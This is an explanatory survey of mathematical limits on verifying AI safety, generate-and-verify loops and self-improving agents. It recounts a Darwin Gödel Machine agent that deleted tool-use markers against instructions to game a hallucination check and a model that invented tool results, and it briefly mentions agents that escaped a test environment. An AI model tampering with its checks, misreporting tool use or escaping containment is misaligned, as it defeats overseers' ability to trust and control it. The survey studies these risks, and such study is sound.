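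The second theorem gives a general criterion for requirements about visible behaviour. The compliant programs are confirmable exactly when a finite record of a program's actions can establish compliance, nothing the program does later can undo it, and a computer can list the records that establish it. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This advice does little to prevent harm, because a program can publish the statement and still cause harm afterwards.

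### A safe program that the verifier cannot pass

It follows that every sound verifier fails to pass some safe programs. In fact it misses infinitely many, since a programmer could fix a finite number of omissions by adding a list of exceptions. Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a missed program for any given verifier. The program, $q$, works as follows:

1. Go through all possible certificates one by one, and run the verifier on each together with $q$'s own code.
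2. If the verifier accepts a certificate, open the safe.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can refer to their own code in this way. If the verifier would accept some certificate for $q$, then $q$ would eventually find that certificate and open the safe, so the verifier would have passed an unsafe program. A sound verifier never does that, so it accepts no certificate for $q$, the search never ends, and the safe stays closed. Therefore $q$ is safe, but the verifier cannot pass it.

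Because $q$ consists of the verifier's code and a wrapper of roughly constant size, a verifier of $n$ bits fails to approve a safe program of about $n$ bits. Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four simple sound verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added between 938 and 949 characters. None of the verifiers approved its own $q$, and none of the four programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps. Adding $q$ to a list of approved programs would produce a different verifier with its own $q$.

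Rejecting $q$ is no loss, because $q$ never does anything useful and behaves exactly like an empty loop, which a verifier can easily pass. Useful programs also have equivalents that a verifier can pass. If a program never opens the safe, it behaves exactly like a copy of itself inside a wrapper that blocks that action, and a verifier can pass the wrapped copy without analysing the code inside. The theorem therefore excludes some code, but it need not exclude anything that a safe program can do.

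That holds only if the wrapper can recognise the harmful action. Amer and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is possible when harm is defined as an action from a fixed list and a monitor can see and stop every action. But harm can also lie in the content of a message. If the recipient will run the message as a program, for example, the monitor has to determine what that program would do, which is the original problem again.

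### Time limits

In practice, programs run under time limits. Whether a program opens the safe within $T$ steps is decidable, since a verifier can run the program for $T$ steps in isolation. One might hope that a clever verifier could read the code and answer sooner. Pérez-Acle's third theorem shows that a verifier that is right about every program can't always do so. The proof uses a program $d$ that runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts:

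1. Run the verifier on $d$'s own code, with time limit $T$.
2. If the verdict is "safe", open the safe. If the verdict is "unsafe", stop without doing anything.

Suppose the verdict comes well before step $T$. If it is "safe", $d$ opens the safe within the limit, and if it is "unsafe", $d$ does nothing, so the verifier is wrong either way. It can be right only if it takes so long that $d$ runs out of time before acting on the verdict. A verifier that is always correct therefore needs about $T$ steps on $d$, to within a constant factor if one program can run inside another with little overhead. The program $d$ stays short because its length grows only with the number of digits in $T$. A limit of a trillion steps adds about 40 bits.

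Pérez-Acle tested eight verifiers, each against its own version of $d$, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The verifier that simulated $d$ for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated $d$ for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin.

In the worst case, a check that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox and watching what happens. A much faster check must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. Proof-carrying code does the latter.

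### Finite machines

The halting problem strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with $m$ bits of memory, counting everything that can change as it runs, has at most $2^m$ states. If it receives no new input and has not opened the safe after $2^m$ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state. From then on it repeats itself, so it will never open the safe. In principle, a verifier could check every such program.

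But 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Pérez-Acle shows that no shortcut works for all programs. By the same argument as before, a verifier that is right about every program with $m$ bits of memory must take on the order of $2^m$ steps on some of them. It must also use at least about $m$ bits of memory. If it used much less, a program with $m$ bits could contain the verifier, run it and do the opposite of what it predicted.

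These are worst-case figures, and a particular program may be far easier, as the water tank was.

### What the theorems leave open

Kang and Kim warn against concluding from the theorems that safety proofs are impossible. The theorems rule out a single procedure that sorts all programs correctly, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no procedure can decide every mathematical question. Amer and colleagues give the example of formally verified operating-system kernels.

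For any given set of axioms, some safe programs have no proof of safety. Kang and Kim conclude that developers should design a system so that a safety proof exists, rather than build it first and hope to find a proof afterwards. This restricts developers, but much less than if verification were impossible.

The theorems also do not show how often a verifier would fail in practice. Amer and colleagues consider filters that inspect a language model's outputs. For any fixed probability distribution over outputs and any small probability $\delta$, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability below $\delta$. This filter holds a finite list of the likeliest permitted outputs and blocks everything else. Undecidability alone therefore does not force a high error rate, although no general method can decide which outputs belong on the list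 when the policy is undecidable.

### Does a missing proof mean that an exploit exists?

Tegmark and Omohundro draw a stronger conclusion from logic. They rely on Kurt Gödel's 1929 completeness theorem, not his better-known incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. They add that computers have finitely many states, and infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI might then find that way.

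For programs with unlimited memory, the inference fails. A verifier could accept exactly the valid proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, that a program is safe. The corresponding $q$ searches for a ZFC proof of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If ZFC proves no false safety claims, $q$ never finds a proof and never opens the safe, so it has neither a safety proof in ZFC nor an exploit. This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, because the axioms of ZFC also hold in unusual structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and in some of these the search succeeds.

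Tegmark and Omohundro limit their claim to finite machines, for which it is correct. If a finite machine is safe, a complete list of the states it can reach, with a calculation for each step, proves it. If no proof exists, at least one of those states must violate the requirement. But a proof of this kind may have up to $2^m$ lines for a machine with $m$ bits of memory.

Engineers who fail to find a proof that a machine is safe cannot conclude that no proof exists. A machine may also be safe even if the shortest proof of its safety is too long to write down. Whether such machines exist depends partly on an open question in complexity theory. Pérez-Acle notes that if all correct verdicts on time-limited programs had short certificates that were quick to check, every problem solvable in exponential time would also have solutions that are quick to check. Most complexity theorists doubt that.

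Failing to find a proof that a system is safe does not show that an exploit exists. The developer still cannot rule one out, which is a good reason for caution when an attacker needs only one. But Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that humanity must have provably safe technology depends on the stronger claim that an unproved system can be broken.

### Claims that verified AI is impossible

Other writers have used similar mathematics to argue that verification cannot make advanced AI safe. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that the AI control problem is unsolvable and that people can at best hope for "safer" AI. He grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code. His conclusion is about what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Undecidability alone does not rule out a proof of safety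 even for such a system, but nobody knows how to produce one.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted, and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. A trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. A system with human-level reasoning can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

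In the simplest case, Panigrahy and Sharan take a system $A$ that always finishes and write a program that runs $A$ on the program's own code. If $A$ answers that the program halts, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. If $A$ is accurate, it can't answer "halts", so the program stops. A person who trusts $A$ can use this reasoning to prove that the program halts, but $A$ cannot give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to harmful behaviour, to time limits, and to systems that answer with probabilities. If a system's probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true values, it must decline to answer about some program that halts with a probability of at least 99%.

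The mathematics is sound, but the definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding. A system fails it by missing a single problem that a person can solve, even one written to defeat that system. The person also has an advantage, because the proof assumes that $A$ is accurate and $A$ may not use that assumption. If developers add the assumption to $A$, they get a new system, for which someone can write a new program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their result does not rule out an accurate and trusted AI that outperforms people at every task people want done.

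Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that no fixed verifier can certify all sufficiently complex cases in which an AI follows a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it. With $P(x)$ for "the behaviour recorded in $x$ follows the policy", Hasan proves that no sound formal theory can prove a statement of the form

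$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

once $n$ is large enough. The obstacle is the second half. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a theory cannot prove $K(x) > n$ for large $n$, whatever $x$ describes. The first half may be easy to prove. Suppose that a car's policy is to keep at least 20 metres from the vehicle ahead, and that $x$ is a log with a million irregular distance readings. A computer can compare each reading with 20, and those comparisons prove that the car followed the policy. Nobody needs to know the log's Kolmogorov complexity, so Hasan's conclusion about certification does not follow from the theorem.

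Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most sweeping claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that better engineering will never make it possible to verify a truly general AI and keep it verified as it changes. For unlimited machines, he relies on Rice's theorem. For finite ones, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds across all possible finite hardware configurations.

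Developers need a proof for one system and one specification, on the hardware they will use, rather than a fully general algorithm. Gumbau Mezquita himself states that safety is decidable for any single fixed finite structure. He adds that the check can take impractically long in the worst case, but that not every specification is that hard.

His argument about self-modifying AI has a similar gap. He proves that, for some methods of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every system whether it will stay safe after its next change. He concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the theorem assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and developers can choose a method that does not. If the water tank's controller could not modify or bypass the interlock, it could rewrite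 itself every minute and the interlock would still keep the level at or below 95.

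## How many possible AI systems are there, and what share would be safe?

The undecidability theorems cover every possible program, but they don't establish how common safe programs are. The share of safe programs matters to anyone who hopes to generate many candidate AI systems and use only those that pass verification. Although the number of candidates is easy to calculate, the share that would be safe is hard to calculate, and nobody has measured it for capable AI.

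### Counting neural networks

Once a developer has fixed the arrangement of a network's units and connections, what remains is to set its numerical parameters, or weights. With $N$ weights of $b$ bits each, there are $2^{bN}$ possible settings. A billion 16-bit weights give

$$2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}800{,}000{,}000},$$

a number with 4.8 billion digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe, about $10^{80}$, has 81.

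There are fewer behaviours than settings, because many settings produce the same behaviour. Take a network with one hidden layer, meaning a layer of units between input and output. Unit $j$ multiplies the input $x$ by weights $w_j$, adds a constant $c_j$, applies a fixed function $\sigma$ and passes the result on through weights $a_j$. The network's output is

$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + c_j).$$

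Reordering the units only reorders the terms in this sum, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains. A layer of $d$ units has $d!$ possible orders, so a layer of 4,096 units has roughly $10^{13{,}000}$ equivalent settings.

Duplication increases if $\sigma$ is the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free scaling factor per hidden unit.

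Counting reordered versions of a network as one system hardly reduces the total, though. A billion weights fill about 60 layers of 4,096 units, and reordering the units within each layer gives around $10^{780{,}000}$ equivalent settings. Dividing the total by that number lowers its exponent, 4.8 billion, by less than 0.02%.

Settings that compute nearly the same function make a bigger difference. If the last four bits of every weight had no practical effect, each behaviour would have about $10^{1.2\text{ billion}}$ settings, and there could still be up to $10^{3.6\text{ billion}}$ behaviours.

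### Why the share depends on the generator

The share of safe systems can change completely depending on how the generator draws candidates, so any estimate has to specify the method. To see this with the water tank, suppose it starts empty and a controller is a table with one entry, "add 5" or "remove 5", for each of the 21 levels 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100. There are $2^{21}$, or 2,097,152, possible tables. The level rises until it reaches a "remove" entry, then moves back and forth there, or stays at zero if the first entry is "remove". The tank overflows only if all 21 entries are "add", so exactly one controller is unsafe.

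If a coin toss decides each entry, the chance of an unsafe controller is less than one in two million. If the generator picks "add" 99% of the time, the chance of an unsafe controller is $0.99^{21}$, or about 81%. Both cases have the same possible controllers and the same specification.

Almost all of the two million controllers from the coin-toss generator are safe, but most are useless. Half never add any water, and only eight fill the tank to 90. One of those eight overflows, so only seven in eight of the useful controllers are safe.

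Training favours systems that accomplish something, so trained systems may be safer or more dangerous than random candidates. The share of random candidates that are safe is therefore only weak evidence of how many trained systems are safe.

### How much of weight space a trained network occupies

Training usually starts from random weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that these weights would already behave like a trained network. Their largest example was Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights.

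1. They started at the trained weights and moved in a straight line in a random direction, until the altered model's predictions differed too much from the original's. The limit was 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, averaged over 20 passages of text.
2. They repeated this for 1,000 directions.
3. From the distances, they estimated the volume of the region in which the model behaves almost identically, giving more weight to places where random starting weights are more likely to fall.

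The estimated chance was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to picking one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The true chance may be much higher. The region stretches very far in a few directions, which random sampling mostly misses, so the simplest version of the method typically gives results millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling more often in directions where the region was likely to stretch far, but they do not know how much error remains. The method also ignores equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space, such as those with reordered units.

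This probability also depends on the choice of generator. In 16-bit form, 31 million weights have only about $10^{149{,}000{,}000}$ settings. If rounding to 16 bits does no harm, a generator that picked all settings with equal probability would produce the trained network far more often than one time in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Part of the gap may exist because the latter figure underestimates the probability. Another likely reason is that random starting weights cluster around zero, and training can move them far from it.

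This is only the chance of drawing one particular network's behaviour. Many other networks would predict text equally well, and nobody has calculated their combined volume or the volume of the safe ones among them.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two versions of an image classifier. They trained one normally and also trained the other to fail on a separate set of images. Both did well on the training images, but the sabotaged version occupied less volume in weight space. This fits the volume hypothesis, the idea that among networks that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up more of that space.

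### Training by guessing

If the hypothesis is right, a random network that happens to fit the training data should usually do well on new data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called guess-and-check. The researchers drew every weight of a small image classifier at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network labelled every training image correctly.

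The classifier had more than 10,000 weights, and the training set had only 2 to 32 images from two classes. Chiang and colleagues note in their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that a network that large can fit every training image and still get 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks with guessed weights were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of improving weights in small steps. The team compared networks that fitted the training images equally well, as judged by a finer measure than the number of correct labels.

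Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had been unfair to gradient descent. They fitted 2,000 networks with each method to 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens, and measured the average accuracy on new images:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights as in Chiang and colleagues | 83.6% |
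| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The original starting weights were so large that gradient descent almost stopped improving the network early in training. Most networks found by guessing did much better than chance, which supports a weak form of the volume hypothesis. But the best networks occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, and gradient descent reaches them much more reliably than guessing does.

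Guessing also quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. A classifier that labels images by coin toss has a one in 65,536 chance of getting 16 images all right, and about a one in four billion chance for 32. Random networks don't follow this formula exactly, but Peleg and Hein had to use tiny training sets because the number of guesses needed grew exponentially with the size of the set.

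Some theory supports the hypothesis. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a random draw from all networks with $D$ layers of $W$ units that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network with $d$ layers of $w$ units could also produce the correct answers, then with high probability the error rate of the randomly drawn network on new examples is at most about

$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that one can build the small network into the large one in a great many ways, since the weights of the spare units can vary without much effect on the output. Simple solutions therefore fill a large volume.

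Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could carry out this draw in practice. A more serious limitation for safety is that the bound applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. A specification may have to hold for every input, including those an attacker picks, so a network with a very low error rate can still violate it.

Random search works much better when it starts near a capable network. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to the weights of language models already trained on large amounts of text, and measured what share of the altered models scored better on particular tasks. The share was negligible for small models and rose with size. In one experiment, they made 5,000 random variants of a model with 3 billion weights that answers questions about images, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. This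 raised accuracy from 56.6% to 69.0%. The same procedure achieved almost nothing on untrained language models.

Gan and Isola measured task scores, not safety. They also found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others, so a developer who selects variants by one score could make other behaviour worse without noticing.

### Programs small enough to count

Exact safety rates exist for much simpler systems. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 possible three-state models in his setting, and 1,850 (67%) never open the safe. The share depends heavily on the requirement. In 53% of the models, the published output does not depend on the secret, but only 14% eventually answer every request. A model that does nothing meets the first two requirements but fails the third.

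He also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple programming language. Every program that opened the safe did so within six steps, so an eight-step test caught them all.

For longer programs, he randomly sampled 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% of these 2.2 million programs were unsafe. The eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the entire sample, a 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs, and a 128-step test missed none.

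When Pérez-Acle tested whether published output depended on a secret, he wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs of a given length, even in longer tests of 4,096 steps. These programs publish the same endless sequence whatever the secret is, but the secret affects their speed, so runs with different secrets have published different amounts when the test stops.

Testing a program for 128 steps is not enough to establish that it is safe. A program can count down from $d$ and then open the safe at step $2d+3$. With $d$ set to a million, it passes a test of two million steps. Random sampling rarely produces such a long delay, but a programmer can easily write one. Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones, and warns that a different sampling method would give different rates.

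The 1.6% figure is even less informative about capable AI. It stayed between 1.4% and 1.9% as program length changed, even though a longer program has more places for the forbidden instruction. Most of the programs probably stop or start repeating themselves before running much of their code, so they are safe in the same way as a tank controller that never adds water. A capable AI agent can carry out long plans with many kinds of actions, which makes it useful but also gives it more ways to cause harm.

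### Safe, useful and provably safe

A candidate is safe if it meets the specification, and useful if it does some task well enough for people to want it. It is provably safe, in the practical sense, if the available verifier can confirm its safety in the available time. For a sound verifier, the chance that a generator's next candidate is both useful and admitted is

$$\Pr(\text{useful}) \times \Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{useful}) \times \Pr(\text{passes} \mid \text{safe and useful}).$$

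For the coin-toss tank controllers, the first factor is eight in 2,097,152 and the second is seven in eight. The third is 1, because a verifier can list every level the tank reaches. The product is about one in 300,000.

For capable AI, benchmarks give some idea of the first factor. No one has measured the second or the third. Measuring the second would require a precise specification of safety and a way to tell which systems meet it, and the third changes whenever verifiers improve. The leading models trained so far are also too few, and their training methods too similar, to be treated as a random sample of what training could produce.

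The huge number of possible systems does not make up for these gaps. If only one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ settings of the billion-weight network were useful and provably safe, there would still be about $10^{4.8\text{ billion}}$ such settings, but no one would ever find one by drawing at random.

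## Does it work to generate candidates and keep only those that pass?

A developer who doesn't know how to build a provably safe system can still search for one. A generator proposes a candidate, a verifier checks it, and the developer keeps it only if it passes. Real generators do much better than random draws from the space of all networks, which would never succeed.

Kang and Kim point out that AI companies already run this loop. In 2026, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and in October it released more than 700 of the manuscripts the model wrote, many with proofs for the proof checker Lean. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July used the same loop, proposing attack programs, running them and keeping the ones that worked.

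### The price of one admission

Suppose a share $f$ of candidates is acceptable, meaning both safe and useful. Each candidate costs $g$ to make and $v$ to check, and the verifier is always right. Let $N$ be the average number of candidates until one passes. The developer always needs the first candidate, and with probability $1-f$ it fails and the search starts again, so

$$N = 1 + (1-f)N, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N = \frac{1}{f}.$$

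One admission therefore costs on average

$$\frac{g+v}{f}.$$

If one candidate in 1,000 is acceptable ($f = 0.001$), and each costs \$100 to make ($g$) and \$10 to check ($v$), finding one that passes costs \$110,000 on average. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 candidates passes, and a 5% chance that none of the first 3,000 does. If the verifier is incomplete and passes only a share $c$ of the acceptable candidates, the average cost rises to $(g+v)/(fc)$.

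The method suits candidates that are cheap to make, such as short programs or proofs. If each candidate were a \$100 million training run, the same success rate would mean spending \$100 billion. A faster verifier would hardly reduce that total, because nearly all of it is the cost of making candidates. A generator with ten times the success rate would cut the total to a tenth.

### How false passes add up

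Now suppose the verifier also passes a share $r$ of the unacceptable candidates. Among all candidates, a share $fc$ is acceptable and passes, and a share $(1-f)r$ is unacceptable and passes anyway. The share of admitted systems that are unacceptable is then

$$\frac{(1-f)\,r}{(1-f)\,r + fc}.$$

With $f = 0.001$ and a verifier that passes every acceptable candidate ($c=1$), this gives:

| Unacceptable candidates that pass | Admitted systems that are unacceptable |
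|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

When bad candidates outnumber good ones by 999 to 1, a verifier that catches 99% of the bad ones still admits about ten bad systems for every good one. For nearly all admitted systems to be good, the false-pass rate has to be far below the share of candidates that are good. If half the candidates are good, a false-pass rate of 1 in 1,000 brings the bad share of admitted systems down to about 0.1%.

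Incompleteness also does more harm with an unsound verifier than with a sound one. If the verifier in the last row passed only a tenth of the acceptable candidates, the share of passing candidates that are bad would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

### When the generator learns to pass

The formula treats $r$ as fixed, but $r$ changes if the developer trains the generator to pass. Take a million candidates from the second row of the table. About 1,000 are acceptable, 999 are unacceptable but pass, and 998,001 fail. Suppose the generator learns to make only the kinds of candidate that passed, in the same proportions. About half of its output is now unacceptable, and the verifier passes all of it. The false-pass rate has risen from 0.1% to 100%, so the verifier no longer filters anything out. If unacceptable candidates that pass are easier to make than acceptable ones, training will favour them and they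 will make up more than half of the output.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator defeating its check in an experiment with coding agents that rewrite their own code. The language model behind the agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run a software tool and invented the results. The researchers wanted the agents to fix this, so they had the software add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

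One version of the agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications without solving the problem. It removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to detect. The agents could not see the checking functions during this run. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see these functions.

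A sound verifier with the right specification does not have this weakness. Soundness applies to every candidate, whatever its source, so the false-pass rate is zero however heavily the generator is optimized to pass. Training can then only make the generator better at producing systems that meet the specification.

If the specification is wrong, the generator will tend to produce candidates that pass by exploiting the error, such as a tank controller that never adds water. The verifier must also be free of exploitable bugs, and the generator must not be able to tamper with it.

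### Learning from counterexamples

With a sound verifier, feedback lets the search use much less computation. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the verifier returns a case in which the candidate fails, and the generator then avoids every candidate that would fail in that case.

The tank that starts empty, where each controller is a table with one "add" or "remove" entry per water level, shows how much this can save. If the specification requires the water to reach 90 and never exceed 100, drawing tables at random would take about 300,000 attempts on average to find one that passes.

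1. The generator proposes a table in which every entry is "remove". The verifier reports that the tank stays at 0 because the entry for level 0 is "remove". This rules out half of all tables at once.
2. The generator changes that entry to "add". The level now moves back and forth between 0 and 5, and the verifier reports the entry for level 5.
3. After 18 such reports, the entries for levels 0 to 85 are all "add". The nineteenth table fills the tank to 90, then removes water, and passes.

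The saving depends on counterexamples that each rule out many candidates at once. A verifier that only reports "no proof found" gives the generator much less information for choosing the next candidate.

### What it means when nothing passes

Kang and Kim prove that a program is not necessarily safe just because a generator fails to break it, however good the generator is. This holds even for a system trained on every known attack.

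In their Proposition 1, a loop tests candidate answers $w$ to a problem $a$, using a check $R(a,w)$ that always finishes. For example, $a$ might be a program to attack and $w$ an input that might break it. The loop answers "yes" at the first success and "no" if a set number of candidates all fail. Every "yes" is correct, since the loop has found an answer. But if no procedure can decide which problems have answers, the loop wrongly answers "no" to infinitely many problems.

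The reason is the same one that makes every sound verifier miss infinitely many safe programs. If the procedure made only a finite number of errors, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions and have a procedure that is right about every problem, which is impossible. This holds for any generator that a computer can run, whether it lists candidates in alphabetical order or has learned from every proof ever written. A better generator finds more of the answers that exist, but some of its "no" answers will still be wrong.

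Removing the limit on the number of candidates does not help. A loop that eventually tries every candidate will find one that passes if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever. The developer can conclude that no candidate passes only if they know in advance how far the search has to go. For the tank that starts empty, checking all the levels it reaches is enough.

A wrong "no" is more dangerous when the loop searches for attacks than when it searches for a safety proof. A developer looking for attacks relies on a "no" as a sign of safety. One looking for a proof acts only on a "yes", so a missed proof loses the developer money and perhaps a good system, but doesn't let a dangerous one through. The proposition also doesn't show how often a "no" is wrong. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all problems, so a strong system's long, unsuccessful search for attacks is still some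 evidence of safety.

Some machine-learning algorithms treat "nothing passed" as a normal result. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A later version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user defines a measure $h$ that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably. The designer must then build an algorithm $A$ whose result on random data $D$ satisfies

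$$\Pr\big(h(A(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Typically, the algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test statistically whether $h$ is low enough. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the user keeps whatever was in place before.

Thomas and colleagues tested this approach on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Their Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found better treatments from three to six months of simulated data. In a second experiment, they predicted university grades using records of 43,303 students. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for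 men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

The guarantee applies to all runs of the algorithm, including those that return no solution. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to five runs in 100 may return an unacceptable solution. If the problem is so hard that 94 runs return nothing, five of the six solutions returned could be unacceptable without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that the user didn't think to measure. *SMC-ES* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for control policies, with a limit on how often a policy may violate its safety constraints or fall short of a promised reward in scenarios drawn from a model of its environment.

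### Gödel machines and their successors

The loop becomes riskier when a system uses it to change itself, since one bad change can affect every later one. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that such a system should rewrite its code only after proving that the change is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. The proof search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards it should maximise and what is known about its environment. It produces new programs, each paired with a proof. The machine switches to a new program if the proof shows that switching now gives higher expected reward than carrying on, which includes the chance of finding a better change later. The new program can replace any of the machine's code, including the proof search.

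Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, however good. Trying all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with proof length, so his design instead runs short programs that write proofs, which can reach some long proofs much sooner. The theorem concerns reward, so it prevents harm only if the reward penalises that harm and the axioms describe the world correctly.

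Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to AI systems. An extra tool might help a coding agent built on one language model and hinder an agent built on another, and nobody can derive that from axioms. Their Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. Each new agent goes into an archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weaker version sometimes leads to a stronger one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a software benchmark, up from 20%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a variant called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent together with its descendants.

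These systems keep Gödel's name but give up the guarantee. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, try to restore part of it with statistics. They test each proposed change on fresh data and allow the $k$-th test an error probability of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, however many tests there are. If each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is therefore at most $\delta$.

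One numerical experiment compared this rule with a quick screening test over 2,000 runs each. With screening alone, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement, while no run did under the stricter rule. The stricter rule needed 8.9 times as many evaluations, and its final success rate was only slightly higher, at 77.7% compared with 75.8%. Allowing every test a 5% error probability worked equally well and needed fewer evaluations. In a second experiment, screening alone made no errors either.

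Stricter tests also reject more real improvements. In a simulated example, a small improvement had a 29% chance of being accepted at an error level of 5%, but a 4.6% chance at the stricter level that the formula gives for the tenth test.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) study agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflow. They limit the share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. When a simple rule kept every change with a higher validation score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were not improvements. Some had scored higher by chance, and reusing the same validation questions favours changes that happen to suit those questions.

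Their method, TRUST, reduced this share to 2.78%. It accepted only about 14% of the real improvements, compared with about 51% under the simple rule, yet the agents' scores rose slightly more, by 24.8 percentage points instead of 23.6. Gao and colleagues can prove only a much weaker limit than the rate they measured. With their settings, the theorem guarantees that changes that lower the score by 10 points or more make up, on average, at most 30% of those accepted, and this depends on an assumption about how misleading reused data can be.

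Both statistical methods concern average performance, and Wu and colleagues note that theirs does not limit rare catastrophic losses. They also forbid the system from changing the evaluator, the test data or the record of errors allowed so far. Schmidhuber's machine may replace its own proof search, but only after proving that doing so is worthwhile. A system that relies on statistical tests has no such proof, and the agent that deleted the markers shows why the system should not be allowed to change its evaluator.

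### Is checking easier than generating?

Generating and checking makes sense only if people or machines can check candidates they could not easily have made themselves. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives clear examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike applies this to AI oversight. People often miss bugs in a large program, but if a second AI points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

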